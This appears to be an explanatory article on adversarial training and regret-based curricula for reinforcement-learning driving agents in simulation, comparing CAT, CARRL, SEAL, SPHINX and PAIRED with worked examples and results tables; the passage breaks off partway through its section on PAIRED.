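# Adversarial training and automatic curricula for driving agents trained jointly with their scenarios

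## The driving agent, the scenario generator and what each is rewarded for

Adversarial training and automatic curriculum learning are two methods of training a self-driving car in simulation. Both pair a driving agent, the learned policy that controls the car, with a scenario generator, the learner or procedure that creates, alters or selects the scenarios in which the agent practises. A scenario is a traffic situation, including its road, its starting positions and the behaviour of the other road users. Adversarial training rewards the generator when the agent fails, while automatic curriculum learning rewards it for scenarios that the agent can learn from at its current level of skill.

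Some scenarios have no safe way out. If a lorry pulls across the road five metres in front of a fast car, any driver will crash. Rewarding a generator for crashes pushes it towards such scenarios, and an agent that meets too many of them may learn nothing useful, or may learn to drive very slowly. Leaving them out altogether means the agent never practises for them. It is therefore an open question whether either method produces an agent that recognises when a crash is unavoidable or soon will be.

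### Driving as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning improves a program by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to driving in the usual way. At each time step the agent observes a state, which consists of the positions and motion of its own car and the surrounding vehicles, and the layout of the road. It then chooses an action, which is an acceleration and a steering command. The simulator advances by a tenth of a second and calculates the reward. Progress along the route raises the reward, while a collision or leaving the road lowers it heavily. The policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. In practice it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

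The rewards of a whole episode, added together, make up the return. Later rewards usually count for a little less, through a discount factor γ just below 1. The expected return of policy π in scenario φ is then

J(π, φ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive time steps and E averages over chance. A scenario in the experiments of Mei and colleagues lasts nine seconds, including one second of recorded history, so the sum is a short one.

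The agent optimises only its reward, so the designers' choice of reward matters. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz et al., 2026) uses a sparse reward that changes only when a vehicle reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road. The agents became very good at reaching goals but did not drive much like people, because they received no reward for comfort, smooth lane changes or respecting speed limits.

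Training of this kind needs closed-loop simulation, in which the agent's actions change what happens next. If the agent brakes late, the next state shows a smaller gap to the vehicle ahead. An open-loop test only plays a recording and compares the agent's proposed actions with those of the human driver, so the agent's mistakes cannot cause a crash. Making a closed-loop simulator resemble real traffic is a separate difficulty. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that a simulator has to match the real distribution of dangerous situations. They describe this as a long-standing problem because driving involves many variables and the dangerous combinations are rare.

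### Recorded traffic and random variation

The simplest source of scenarios is recorded traffic. In log replay, the simulator puts the agent in the place of one recorded vehicle and moves the others along their recorded paths. Large datasets exist for this purpose, including the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with roughly 100,000 scenarios. Log replay is realistic almost by definition, but most recorded traffic is uneventful, and the replayed cars do not respond if the agent behaves differently from the driver it replaced.

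Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why recording more data does not easily fix this. In safety-critical perception tasks, common examples often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the standard methods for rebalancing data usually cope with ratios below a thousand to one. Each training step estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the neural network's parameters, by averaging over a batch of samples. Even if ordinary driving contributes nothing to that gradient on average, it still adds noise. Liu and Feng compare the normal estimate with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero. Under that assumption, both are correct on average, but the variance of the normal estimate is at least 1/p times larger, where p is the probability of a critical event. For an event that occurs once in a million samples,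 that factor is a million.

The proof makes the idealised assumptions that ordinary samples cancel out and that the size of a sample's gradient does not depend on whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold roughly at the start of training. The practical conclusion does not depend on the exact factor, though, and it implies that as the agent improves, it gets into fewer dangerous moments and so has less and less to learn from. The rarity of these moments also slows testing, and Liu and Feng say that an evaluation on ordinary roads would take hundreds of millions of miles.

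The other baseline is random variation, called domain randomisation. The designer lists what can vary, such as starting positions, speeds or the number of cars, and the simulator draws every combination with equal probability. This produces more variety than a log, but random draws rarely produce the structures that matter. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows this problem using mazes. Randomly placed blocks seldom form walls, so an agent that practises among them fails in a real maze.

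Koprulu and colleagues use the same name for something slightly different, uniform sampling from a library of recorded scenarios. With 1,000 training scenarios, a curriculum that replayed the more useful ones more often reached 99 per cent success on unseen scenarios a billion simulation steps earlier than uniform sampling, and took 77 per cent less time. Success means reaching the goal; the study counts collisions separately. With 80,000 scenarios, the best curriculum still improved sample efficiency by 72 per cent, but a fixed rule that favoured dense traffic did as well. Adaptation clearly helps, but some of the gain at the largest scale does not require the generator to learn.

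In all these methods, the agent's goal is to maximise its return over whatever scenarios it gets. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lamarck's Driving School* that replay, curriculum learning and adversarial training differ mainly in how they construct the distribution of scenarios.

### Two boundaries and three groups of scenarios

Mei and colleagues call a scenario solvable if at least one possible policy gets through it safely. The physical boundary separates solvable scenarios from unsolvable ones. It depends on the car, the road and the other road users, and training does not move it. The capability boundary separates the scenarios the current agent solves from those it fails. Training is meant to push the capability boundary outwards, ideally as far as the physical boundary.

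*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tests driving agents in simulation on a corridor whose free width varies from run to run. The physical boundary is 1.84 metres, the width of the car's body, because no driver can fit the car through a narrower gap. The test also records how often the agent tries to continue, and one agent, TFv6, has a clear threshold width below which it refuses. This threshold may differ from the capability boundary, since an agent may decline gaps it could get through or attempt gaps in which it gets stuck. The difference between what an agent can do and what it attempts is important to the question of recognition.

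*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) looks for pairs of nearly identical states on either side of the driving model's capability boundary. The model recovers from one state and keeps its lane for a minimum time, such as 12.5 seconds, but fails to do so from the other.

The two boundaries sort scenarios into three groups. The agent has mastered the scenarios inside its capability boundary. Those between the capability boundary and the physical boundary are solvable, but the agent fails them. Those beyond the physical boundary are unsolvable. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider the solvable but failed group the most informative, because those failures are physically avoidable and each points to something the driving system could do better.

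The physical boundary between solvable and unsolvable scenarios depends on what the driver is assumed to be able to do. Ruan and colleagues start from an ideal driver who reacts instantly and brakes as hard as the car allows. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, this driver needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Adding a reaction delay lengthens that distance and makes more scenarios unsolvable. Allowing steering can make some of them solvable, because a car that cannot stop in time may still be able to swerve.

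### What the generator maximises

Adversarial training is a game with opposed interests. The agent chooses a policy π to maximise the return, and the generator chooses a scenario φ to minimise the same quantity:

max over π, min over φ, of J(π, φ)

A real generator produces a distribution of scenarios, often by altering recorded ones, and the formula averages over that distribution. The formula has no term for what other drivers could have done. If the generator can produce unsolvable scenarios, they are the surest way to a low return. Dennis and colleagues observed this in their mazes, where a generator with this objective walled off the goal.

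Mei and colleagues describe how unavoidable crashes harm a driving agent's training. When a crash is certain, the return is a large negative number whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot learn from these attempts which action was better. They expect an agent with many such experiences to become over-conservative, driving so cautiously to avoid crashes that it finishes its route slowly or not at all.

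A regret-based curriculum changes the generator's half of the game. Regret is the best achievable return in a scenario minus the return that the current agent gets there:

Regret(π, φ) = max over π′ of J(π′, φ) − J(π, φ)

The generator maximises this difference, the regret, and the agent minimises it. This changes little for the agent, because the best achievable return in a given scenario is constant, so lowering the regret is the same as raising the return. The generator, however, is now rewarded only for scenarios in which some driver could have done better than the agent. A scenario the agent has mastered has almost no regret, and an unsolvable one has none, provided that every driver fares equally badly in it.

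Dennis and colleagues connect these choices with old rules for decisions under ignorance. Uniform sampling corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the adversarial game to Wald's maximin rule, and the regret objective to Savage's minimax regret. They also prove that a policy that minimises its worst regret succeeds in every scenario where success is possible, under two conditions. Some policy must be able to do this, and the gap in return between the lowest-scoring success and the highest-scoring failure must be larger than both the spread among successes and the spread among failures. Driving rewards may or may not meet the second condition.

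The best achievable return is rarely known, so practical systems estimate regret, with varying accuracy. Many avoid the problem by working with the success probability p, the share of attempts in which the current agent solves a scenario. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, define learnability, the amount that the agent would gain from training on a scenario, as

p(1 − p)

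The product p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a scenario, is 0 if the agent always or never solves the scenario, 0.09 at a success rate of 90 per cent, and at its maximum of 0.25 at 50 per cent. The reasoning is that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement.

The formula p(1 − p) is a special case of p(p* − p), which Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) use in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Here p is the agent's current probability of success and p* is that of the best possible policy. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, p* − p is exactly the regret, so the score is the regret multiplied by p. The score becomes p(1 − p) when p* = 1, and it is 0 in an unsolvable scenario because p* and p are both 0. Tzannetos and colleagues derive the rule from a learner's expected progress in two very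 simple settings.

The extra factor p makes sense when only success is rewarded, because an agent that never succeeds then gets no signal. It makes less sense in driving with a graded reward, where one failed attempt can still be better than another. Rutherford and colleagues restrict the method to deterministic tasks that end in either success or failure. The definition of p also matters. Koprulu and colleagues let one policy drive all the vehicles and defined p as the fraction of vehicles that reached their goals in an episode. Their success-based curricula then drifted towards scenarios with few vehicles, because a single failure changes the fraction most in those scenarios.

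A simpler weight is 1 − p, the failure probability. Mei and colleagues sample scenarios in proportion to it, so that the agent trains more on the scenarios it fails most often. If success is the only reward and the best policy always solves a scenario, 1 − p equals the regret. For an unsolvable scenario, 1 − p is 1, the maximum weight. Rutherford and colleagues tested this weight on a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. It did about as well as p(1 − p) when they allowed only solvable levels, but poorly when they removed that restriction, because it favoured impossible levels. Using 1 − p therefore requires a separate solvability check, which Mei and colleagues build into their generator.

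Regret, p(1 − p) and 1 − p are all proxies for the agent's performance after training on the scenarios. Ye and colleagues measure that performance directly. They train copies of the agent on competing scenario distributions, test each copy, and continue with the best. This reduced the performance loss by up to 25 per cent compared with their baseline. It also requires a round of training for every candidate distribution, which is why most systems use a formula instead.

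### A worked example: an obstacle in the lane

In an illustrative example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a stationary obstacle appears in its lane. The car can brake but cannot steer around it. The generator controls only the distance at which the obstacle appears, and can choose 60, 40 or 20 metres.

A driver with speed v and reaction time t travels v·t metres before braking and another v²/(2a) metres while braking at deceleration a. At 20 m/s, the best driver reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², so the physical boundary is 6 + 25 = 31 metres. The current agent reacts in 1.0 second and brakes at 6 m/s², so the capability boundary is 20 + 33.3 = 53.3 metres. If the obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance, the car hits it at √(v² − 2a·b), where b is the distance left for braking after the reaction time. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the agent has 20 metres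 left to brake and hits it at √(400 − 240) = 12.6 m/s. If it is 20 metres away, the agent has no distance left to brake and hits it at 20 m/s.

Let the return be minus the impact speed, so that regret is the agent's impact speed minus the best driver's.

| Obstacle appears at | Agent's impact speed | Best driver's impact speed | Regret | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 | mastered |
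| 40 m | 12.6 m/s | 0 m/s | 12.6 | solvable but failed |
| 20 m | 20 m/s | 13.3 m/s | 6.7 | unsolvable |

A generator that maximises impact speed picks 20 metres, while one that maximises regret picks 40. If they could choose any distance, the first would earn the same reward at 2 metres as at 20, because the agent hits at full speed from anywhere within 20 metres. Regret would peak at about 16.4 m/s at exactly 31 metres, the limit of what the best driver can manage. This fits a warning by Ruan and colleagues that generators constrained mainly by physical feasibility can collapse onto extreme cases close to the limit.

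The success-based score p(1 − p) is zero at every distance in the example, including the one that regret selects, because the agent is deterministic and p is 1 at 60 metres and 0 at the other distances. If the reaction time instead varies evenly between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds, the agent stops in time on only some attempts when the obstacle appears between 47.3 and 59.3 metres away, and p(1 − p) peaks at 53.3 metres, on the capability boundary. The peak would move to shorter distances as the agent improved. Regret therefore selects the hardest solvable case from the start, while p(1 − p) starts with the easiest case that the agent still fails. The weight 1 − p is 1 at both 40 and 20 metres, so it ranks them equally.

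The regret generator's preference for 40 metres also depends on the reward. A designer might well penalise squared impact speed, because the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed. Regret is then 160 at 40 metres and 400 − 176 = 224 at 20 metres, so the regret generator also picks the unsolvable scenario. This can happen because a touch at walking pace is penalised hardly more than a clean stop. Without a clear gap between success and failure, the condition in the proof by Dennis and colleagues does not hold. A fixed penalty of 500 for any crash would restore the gap. Regret would rise to 660 at 40 metres but stay at 224 at 20 metres, where both drivers crash and receive the penalty.

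Those 224 units, or 6.7 m/s in the table, measure how much an agent can still improve in the unsolvable scenario. The best driver cannot avoid the crash at 20 metres, but by braking early and hard it cuts the impact speed from 20 m/s to 13.3 m/s, which removes 56 per cent of the energy. Unsolvable scenarios give no useful signal when every crash carries the same penalty, but an agent can learn from them if the penalty grows with impact speed. Many designs still discard them. *SPHINX* (2026), for example, excludes scenarios in which no policy could have prevented the collision, so that each failure points to a weakness of the agent. This rule is sensible for diagnosis, but a training set built with it contains no case in which reducing the severity of a crash is the best available action. The agent in the braking example would also not learn to approach the obstacle more slowly, because its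 approach speed is fixed; on a real road, that speed partly determines which scenarios are solvable.

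## A generator rewarded for crashes: closed-loop adversarial training (CAT)

The idea of training a learner against a hostile opponent came to driving from robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues trained a simulated robot alongside a second network that pushed on it. Both acted at every time step and shared one reward, which the robot's policy tried to raise and the second network tried to lower. An extra force can also represent a change in friction or mass, an observation that *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits to Pinto. In theory, the game has an equilibrium where neither side gains by changing its policy alone, and the robot's policy is most robust there. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes this equilibrium as hard to find because the optimisation problem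 lacks the regular shape that would guide both players towards it.

An early version for driving was *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (Gupta, Coleman and Siegel, 2020). In the CARLA simulator, one car learned to cause collisions while another learned to avoid them. In non-hostile conditions, the avoiding car then travelled further and lasted longer before failing than a car trained without an adversary. But rewarding a car for collisions does not make it drive like a person, and an agent that learns to avoid unrealistic manoeuvres may be no safer on a real road.

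*CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by starting from recorded traffic and altering the path of one other car, the opponent. Its objective is the max-min game from the previous section, with the generator restricted to traffic that resembles real driving. The training is closed-loop because the generator bases each attack on the agent's current behaviour.

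### How CAT builds an attack

Each training episode has five steps.

1. CAT draws a recorded scenario at random. It lasts nine seconds, of which the first stays as recorded and the other eight are open to change. The Waymo dataset labels one road user in each scenario as relevant to the recorded driver, and CAT makes it the opponent.
2. DenseTNT, a network trained to predict human traffic, proposes 32 paths that the opponent might take, each with a probability.
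3. CAT retrieves the agent's five most recent drives through the same scenario, as an estimate of where the agent will go this time.
4. It compares every proposed path with every stored drive, 160 pairs in all, and checks whether the outlines of the two cars ever overlap.
5. It gives each path a score and selects the highest. The opponent follows that path while the agent drives, and the agent learns from the result. The new drive joins the stored ones.

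The score of path i is

score(i) = P(path i) × Σⱼ P(drive j) × C(i, j)

P(path i) is the traffic model's probability for path i. P(drive j) is the probability that the agent's policy gave to its actions in stored drive j. C(i, j) is the collision term, which is 0 if the two cars never touch and 0.99ᵏ if they first touch at time step k. Later collisions count for less because traffic predictions become less certain further ahead. At ten steps a second, a collision after two seconds has a weight of 0.82 and one after eight seconds has a weight of 0.45.

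Suppose, for illustration, that the five stored drives are equally likely. A common manoeuvre with probability 0.30 hits the agent in one of them after five seconds and scores 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.036. A rare cut-in with probability 0.05 hits the agent in all five after two seconds and scores 0.05 × 1 × 0.82 = 0.041, so CAT selects the cut-in. A manoeuvre that never hits the agent scores 0, however common it is. Low probability therefore reduces a manoeuvre's score but doesn't rule it out, and the score doesn't account for whether the agent could avoid the crash.

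The three factors come from Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues want the joint probability of both cars' future paths, given that the cars collide, but they cannot compute it directly. They assume that the agent responds to the opponent but the opponent does not respond to the agent. The joint probability is then proportional to the probability of the opponent's path, times the probability of the agent's response to that path, times the probability that the two collide. They get the first factor from an existing prediction network and the third from simple geometry.

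The middle factor is harder to estimate, because simulating the agent's response to each of 32 paths would take 32 simulations. CAT avoids these by using the stored drives, which are only approximate because each records a response to an earlier version of the scenario. Zhang and colleagues also considered a network that predicts human responses, but rejected it because an agent still in training does not drive like the people in the data.

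This makes the search fast enough to run during training. CAT needs about 3.3 seconds per scenario, while STRIVE, an earlier method that finds attacks by gradient-based optimisation, needs about 153 seconds. For 10,000 episodes, the search would take about nine hours with CAT and almost 18 days with STRIVE.

CAT's speed does not make it much less effective. Zhang and colleagues attacked three fixed drivers in 100 test scenarios. Under CAT, a driver that repeated the recorded human path crashed in 91 per cent of the scenarios, a rule-based controller in 86 per cent, and an agent already trained by reinforcement learning in 69 per cent. Under STRIVE, the figures were 85, 82 and 66 per cent. The attacks did not cause all of these crashes, since the rule-based controller crashed in 34 per cent of the unaltered scenarios and the trained agent in 14 per cent.

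### Crash rates before and after

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 500 scenarios from the Waymo data, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and ran them in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. They trained four agents from scratch with the same learning algorithm, TD3. The first trained only on the recorded traffic. The second faced attacks from a hand-written rule that steers the opponent onto the agent's planned route. The third faced attacks that CAT's method had computed against the recorded human driver before training began. The fourth faced new CAT attacks throughout training. The team tested every agent on recorded traffic and on new CAT attacks aimed at that agent.

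| Training scenarios | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crash rate, under attack | Route completion, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks fixed in advance | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

CAT reduced crashes by 6.5 percentage points in recorded traffic and by 15.2 points under attack, with almost no loss of progress. The agent with fixed attacks is the most useful comparison, because it shows what adapting to the learner adds: its crash rate under attack was almost nine points higher than CAT's. (One pair of entries needs caution. Zhang and colleagues report 63.48 ± 1.46 per cent route completion under attack for two different agents, and an exact match down to the spread may be a copying error.)

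Even the best of these agents still drives poorly, crashing in more than one recorded scenario in eight. The experiment also covers only attacks by a single vehicle, with no hostile pedestrians or cyclists. Zhang and colleagues did not check which of the attacked scenarios were solvable, so the remaining 28 per cent could be mostly mistakes or mostly crashes that no driver could have prevented. The figure therefore does not show how far the agent's capability boundary lies from the physical boundary.

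### Attacks that leave no useful action

The main theoretical objection to this design, raised in the previous section, is that an agent learns little from a crash it cannot avoid. The reason can be seen in TD3, which trains a critic, a network Q(s, a) that predicts the return after taking action a in state s, and moves the policy in the direction in which Q rises. If the agent crashes whatever it does, and every crash carries the same penalty, then the slope ∂Q/∂a is zero and the policy has no direction in which to move. In practice the critic is imperfect and its slope is rarely exactly zero, so the policy may follow random errors. Adversarial training is meant to fix the shortage of informative samples that Liu and Feng describe, but a generator that produces many unsolvable attacks can bring the shortage back.

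CAT's reward gives the agent credit for forward progress and subtracts a fixed amount for a collision, whatever the impact speed (1 by default in MetaDrive). It therefore gives no credit for braking that only softens a crash, which was the best available action in the earlier example of an obstacle 20 metres ahead. An agent trained this way has no incentive to learn what to do once a crash is certain, and so no incentive to recognise when a crash is certain.

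Episodes with an unavoidable crash waste training time, and they can also distort the critic's estimates for ordinary driving. The crash lowers the estimates for the moments before it. Because a neural network tends to give similar estimates to similar inputs, the estimate for an ordinary approach to a junction may fall too. The agent may then learn to slow down whenever another car is near, rather than only when it is running out of ways to avoid a crash.

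It is uncertain how far this applies to CAT. Its attacks target the agent's recent paths, so the agent can often escape by taking a different one. The fall in crashes under attack also suggests that many of the attacks were avoidable, and the traffic model favours paths that people actually drive. But the opponent's path is fixed once the episode starts, and one that hits all five of the agent's stored paths early gets a high score even if the agent had no way to avoid it. AlignADV, a later system that uses CAT as a baseline, addresses solvability directly.

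The clearest evidence of over-conservative driving in the CAT experiments comes from the agent trained against the hand-written rule. It crashed less in recorded traffic than the agent trained without attacks, 15.6 against 19.9 per cent, but its route completion was more than ten points lower. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the rule and CAT to realism, since CAT's traffic model keeps the opponent's behaviour close to that of human drivers. Unsolvable attacks are one possible cause of the over-conservative driving, but an agent could also learn to stop too readily from solvable ones. The rule puts the opponent on the agent's route to shrink the space it can drive in, and if the route is often blocked, stopping is often correct.

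### An adversary that wins too easily

Even when a solution exists, the agent may be too weak to find it. Song (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*, argues that winning is much easier for an adversary than for the agent it attacks, so the adversary quickly settles on a worst case from which the agent cannot learn unless an expert intervenes. Song's comparison covers five simulated tasks, none of them driving. With the method of Pinto and colleagues, a walking robot on an obstacle course earned an average reward of 8, against 292 with ordinary reinforcement learning. A lunar lander earned 28 against 265, and two other legged robots earned less than a tenth of their reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The results were close only on the fifth task, walking with failing motors, at 289 against 301.

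The adversary's strength seems to matter more than the principle of training against one. Another adversarial method in the same comparison, which disturbs the robot's own actions by a limited amount, came within about 6 per cent of ordinary reinforcement learning on every task and slightly exceeded it on one. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that a strong adversary makes the game hard for the agent being trained, and its remedy is to tune the adversary's strength by hand so that the agent can still reach its normal performance.

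In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) present CARRL, a method that limits how often the adversary can act. Unlike CAT, CARRL has the other cars drive normally while the adversary falsifies what the agent observes. Each observation consists of 26 numbers that describe the agent's motion and the six nearest cars. At each of up to 30 time steps, the adversary decides whether to attack and picks a target acceleration for the agent. A search then finds small changes to the 26 numbers that make the agent's network produce that acceleration. The adversary can attack only five times per episode, so it has to save its attacks for critical moments.

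CARRL also drops the shared reward. In a zero-sum game, an adversary can gain reward by slowing the agent, so it may waste effort on disturbances that endanger nobody. CARRL's adversary gets a reward of 1 for a collision or similar safety failure and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if such a failure occurs. Because attacks are rare, CARRL stores the agent's experience of them separately and draws half of every training batch from that store. It also constrains the agent's choice of action under false readings to stay close to its choice under true ones.

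Wei and colleagues tested one manoeuvre, a left turn across traffic, in which the agent controls only its acceleration. The table shows the success rate at three limits on how far the adversary may change each number. The comparison column gives the best result among six other methods. At all three limits, that result came from a standard algorithm with an added safety constraint.

| Largest change to a reading | CARRL | Best other method |
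|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 96.3% | 68.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.6% | 48.2% |
| 0.07 | 61.3% | 38.7% |

The abstract's claim of at least 22.66 per cent fewer collisions refers to the last row, where the collision rate fell from 61.33 to 38.67 per cent. That is a drop of 22.66 percentage points, or 37 per cent in relative terms. CARRL probably leads partly because it had trained against the adversary used in the test and the other methods had not.

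Without any attack, CARRL and PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, both completed every turn, but CARRL was slower, averaging 11.0 m/s to PPO's 13.0 m/s. Wei and colleagues regard this loss of speed as a justified trade-off. The caution is mild, since the car still finishes every turn, which also shows that safe turns were possible in this traffic. CARRL's attacks hide a safe action from the agent without removing it, so we can learn little from the experiment about situations with no safe action.

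Wei and colleagues also trained a variant of CARRL without the attack budget, so its adversary could attack at every step. This agent drove recklessly and did worse than CARRL both in undisturbed traffic and under the limited attacks. They attribute this to the agent seeing too few clean observations to learn normal driving, and so overfitting to the disturbances. Under constant attack, the condition it had trained for, it succeeded slightly more often than CARRL but also collided more often. CARRL had more episodes in which the car neither collided nor crossed the junction.

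### Drivers that learn one style of attack

An agent can also learn to survive its own generator's attacks without learning to handle much else. CAT's test under attack cannot detect this, because the same method produces the training and test attacks. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and three others. CAT measures danger only by collisions, so it ignores attacks that force the agent to swerve or brake hard. Its opponent cannot react once the episode has started. The opponent also often behaves unlike a human, driving straight at the agent without trying to avoid it.

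SEAL keeps CAT's 32 candidate paths but changes how it selects and executes them. A neural network predicts two quantities for each path, and SEAL ranks the paths by their sum. The first measures how close the cars will come:

f_coll = exp(−d/8)

where d is the smallest distance between them in metres. It equals 1 at contact and 0.37 at eight metres. The second rises towards 1 as the agent departs further from its previous drive. A near miss that forces a sharp swerve can therefore outrank a light collision to which the agent barely responds.

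The opponent begins by following the selected path. Shortly before the predicted moment of greatest danger, it switches to a policy that responds to the agent. This policy chooses among skills, which are short manoeuvres of ten time steps that SEAL has extracted from simulated driving. The opponent uses skills such as cutting in or braking dangerously, taken from drives that ended in a collision or near miss. Because the skills come from recorded action sequences, the opponent's movements stay closer to ordinary driving.

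Stoler and colleagues trained agents on the 400-scenario training set either without attacks or with attacks from CAT, SEAL or GOOSE, an earlier system that learns to bend the opponent's path. They used a different learning algorithm from Zhang and colleagues and defined success as reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. The tests included attacks from all three generators and 100 unaltered recordings chosen for unusually risky interactions between vehicles. The table gives the median success rate over four training runs.

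| Test scenarios | No attacks in training | CAT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, ordinary | 48% | 50% | 59% |
| Recorded, risky | 28% | 24% | 38% |
| Attacked by GOOSE | 41% | 35% | 44% |
| Attacked by CAT | 32% | 32% | 42% |
| Attacked by SEAL | 33% | 31% | 38% |

CAT training did not raise the success rate even against CAT's own attacks. It reduced crashes from 46 to 32 per cent, but the share of drives that left the road rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often their agents left the road, so some of the crashes they avoided may also have been replaced by drives off the road. Their steady route completion is evidence against a large effect of this kind, and the change of learning algorithm could explain part of what Stoler and colleagues saw.

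On the risky recordings, the CAT-trained agent and the agent trained without attacks both crashed in 38 per cent of scenarios. The CAT-trained agent's success rate was four points lower. With 100 scenarios, that gap is too small to show that CAT did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Slowing down out of caution can itself cause a crash. In one of these recordings, a human driver merges safely to the right, but the CAT-trained agent starts to merge late, hesitates and slows down, and another car hits it from behind.

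There is also little doubt that the risky recordings can be solved, because the human driver's own path succeeded in 97 per cent of them when Stoler and colleagues replayed it. SEAL's agent, the best of the four, solved 38 per cent. Nearly all its failures therefore lie between its capability boundary and the physical boundary, where training could still help.

SEAL's attacks were milder than CAT's but almost as difficult for the driving agents. Across all tested agents, the average success rate was 31.9 per cent under SEAL's attacks and 29.6 per cent under CAT's. The average closing speed at impact fell from 4.1 m/s with CAT to 3.0 m/s with SEAL, and severe head-on collisions fell from 5.9 to 3.6 per cent. SEAL's milder attacks produced a better driver, which is consistent with the argument that unsolvable attacks waste training. This does not prove the argument, because SEAL also changed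 the selection rule and made the opponent reactive, and Stoler and colleagues did not measure how many attacks were solvable. Removing either of those two changes worsened results in all five tests.

### Diagnosing a failure before searching for more

SEAL and CAT both rank attacks by their outcome. *SPHINX* objects that an outcome does not identify its cause. Two crashes can reduce the agent's reward by the same amount even if the agent detected the other car too late in one and detected it but steered erratically in the other. A generator guided only by reward may keep producing whichever crash is easiest to cause. Reward also gives little guidance when the generator is too weak to cause failures often, or when the agent is so weak that it fails in almost every scenario and none stands out.

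SPHINX therefore examines the agent's drive frame by frame before generating scenarios. It measures how much of the image evidence behind a decision lies outside the relevant parts of the scene, how widely the chosen controls vary when the calculation is repeated with small random changes, and how abruptly the controls change between frames. It uses a weighted sum of these measures to find suspicious moments. A vision-language model then labels the behaviour around each moment as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and writes a diagnosis, which a language model turns into a new scenario for the BeamNG.tech simulator. If the scenario fails to run, breaks physical limits or no longer provokes the diagnosed fault, SPHINX repairs or rejects it. SPHINX then retrains the agent on its original data and the new scenarios.

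SPHINX retrained four existing driving networks this way. Before retraining, their average success rates on a set of critical scenarios ranged from 22 to 37 per cent. The range was 42–54 per cent after retraining on scenarios from ChatScene, which relies on a language model's general knowledge of traffic, and 58–70 per cent with those from LLM-Attacker, which uses several language models to choose and direct attackers. With SPHINX's scenarios, it was 86–93 per cent. The test set pooled critical scenarios from the competing methods, including SPHINX, so each method's networks were tested partly on the kind of scenario they had trained on. The comparison omits CAT and includes nothing like SEAL's recordings of real traffic.

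The rule against unavoidable collisions, described in the previous section, tests whether other vehicles obey traffic law more than whether the agent can avoid a collision. SPHINX requires the other vehicles to keep to their lanes and directions, and its example of an unavoidable collision is a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic. Yet wrong-way drivers are one of the five test categories, and the retrained networks succeed in 81 to 93 per cent of those scenarios, so many such encounters are evidently solvable. A vehicle that obeys every rule can also leave the agent no room to avoid a collision.

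One wrong-way encounter partly addresses the question of recognition. Before retraining, the agent saw the oncoming car but kept its throttle open and its steering almost straight. It braked fully only in the last of the selected frames, when, according to the SPHINX team, it was too late to respond. After retraining, it released the throttle and braked at about 40 per cent of full force while the car was still approaching. The two sequences cover different stretches of the drive, frames 170 to 180 and frames 120 to 132, so they do not show how much earlier the agent began braking. They also do not show whether it learned to estimate how much room is left or to brake for any car coming towards it in its lane. Testing this would require some oncoming cars that leave ample room and others that leave none.

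## A generator rewarded for regret: PAIRED and its successors

A generator that maximises regret should receive no reward for a crash that no driver could have avoided. However, calculating regret requires knowing how well the best driver would have done. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which Dennis and colleagues built around this objective, replaces the unknown best driver with a second agent that learns alongside the first. If the second agent gets through a scenario, the scenario is solvable. Most experiments with PAIRED and its successors use mazes, walking robots or an empty race track, so they test the objective more than they test driving in traffic.

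### A game with three players

Three networks learn together: the generator, the trained agent (the "protagonist") and the second agent (the "antagonist"). Each round has four steps.

1. The generator builds a scenario. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks.
2. Both agents attempt the scenario several times, separately.
3. PAIRED estimates the regret as the second agent's best return minus the trained agent's mean return.
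4. The generator and the second agent learn to raise this estimate, and the trained agent learns to lower it.

Suppose an agent's return is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. In an unsolvable scenario, both agents always fail, so the regret estimate and the generator's reward are 0 − 0 = 0. The reward is also 0 when both agents always succeed, because 1 − 1 = 0. If the second agent succeeds at least once and the trained agent succeeds in one attempt out of four, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

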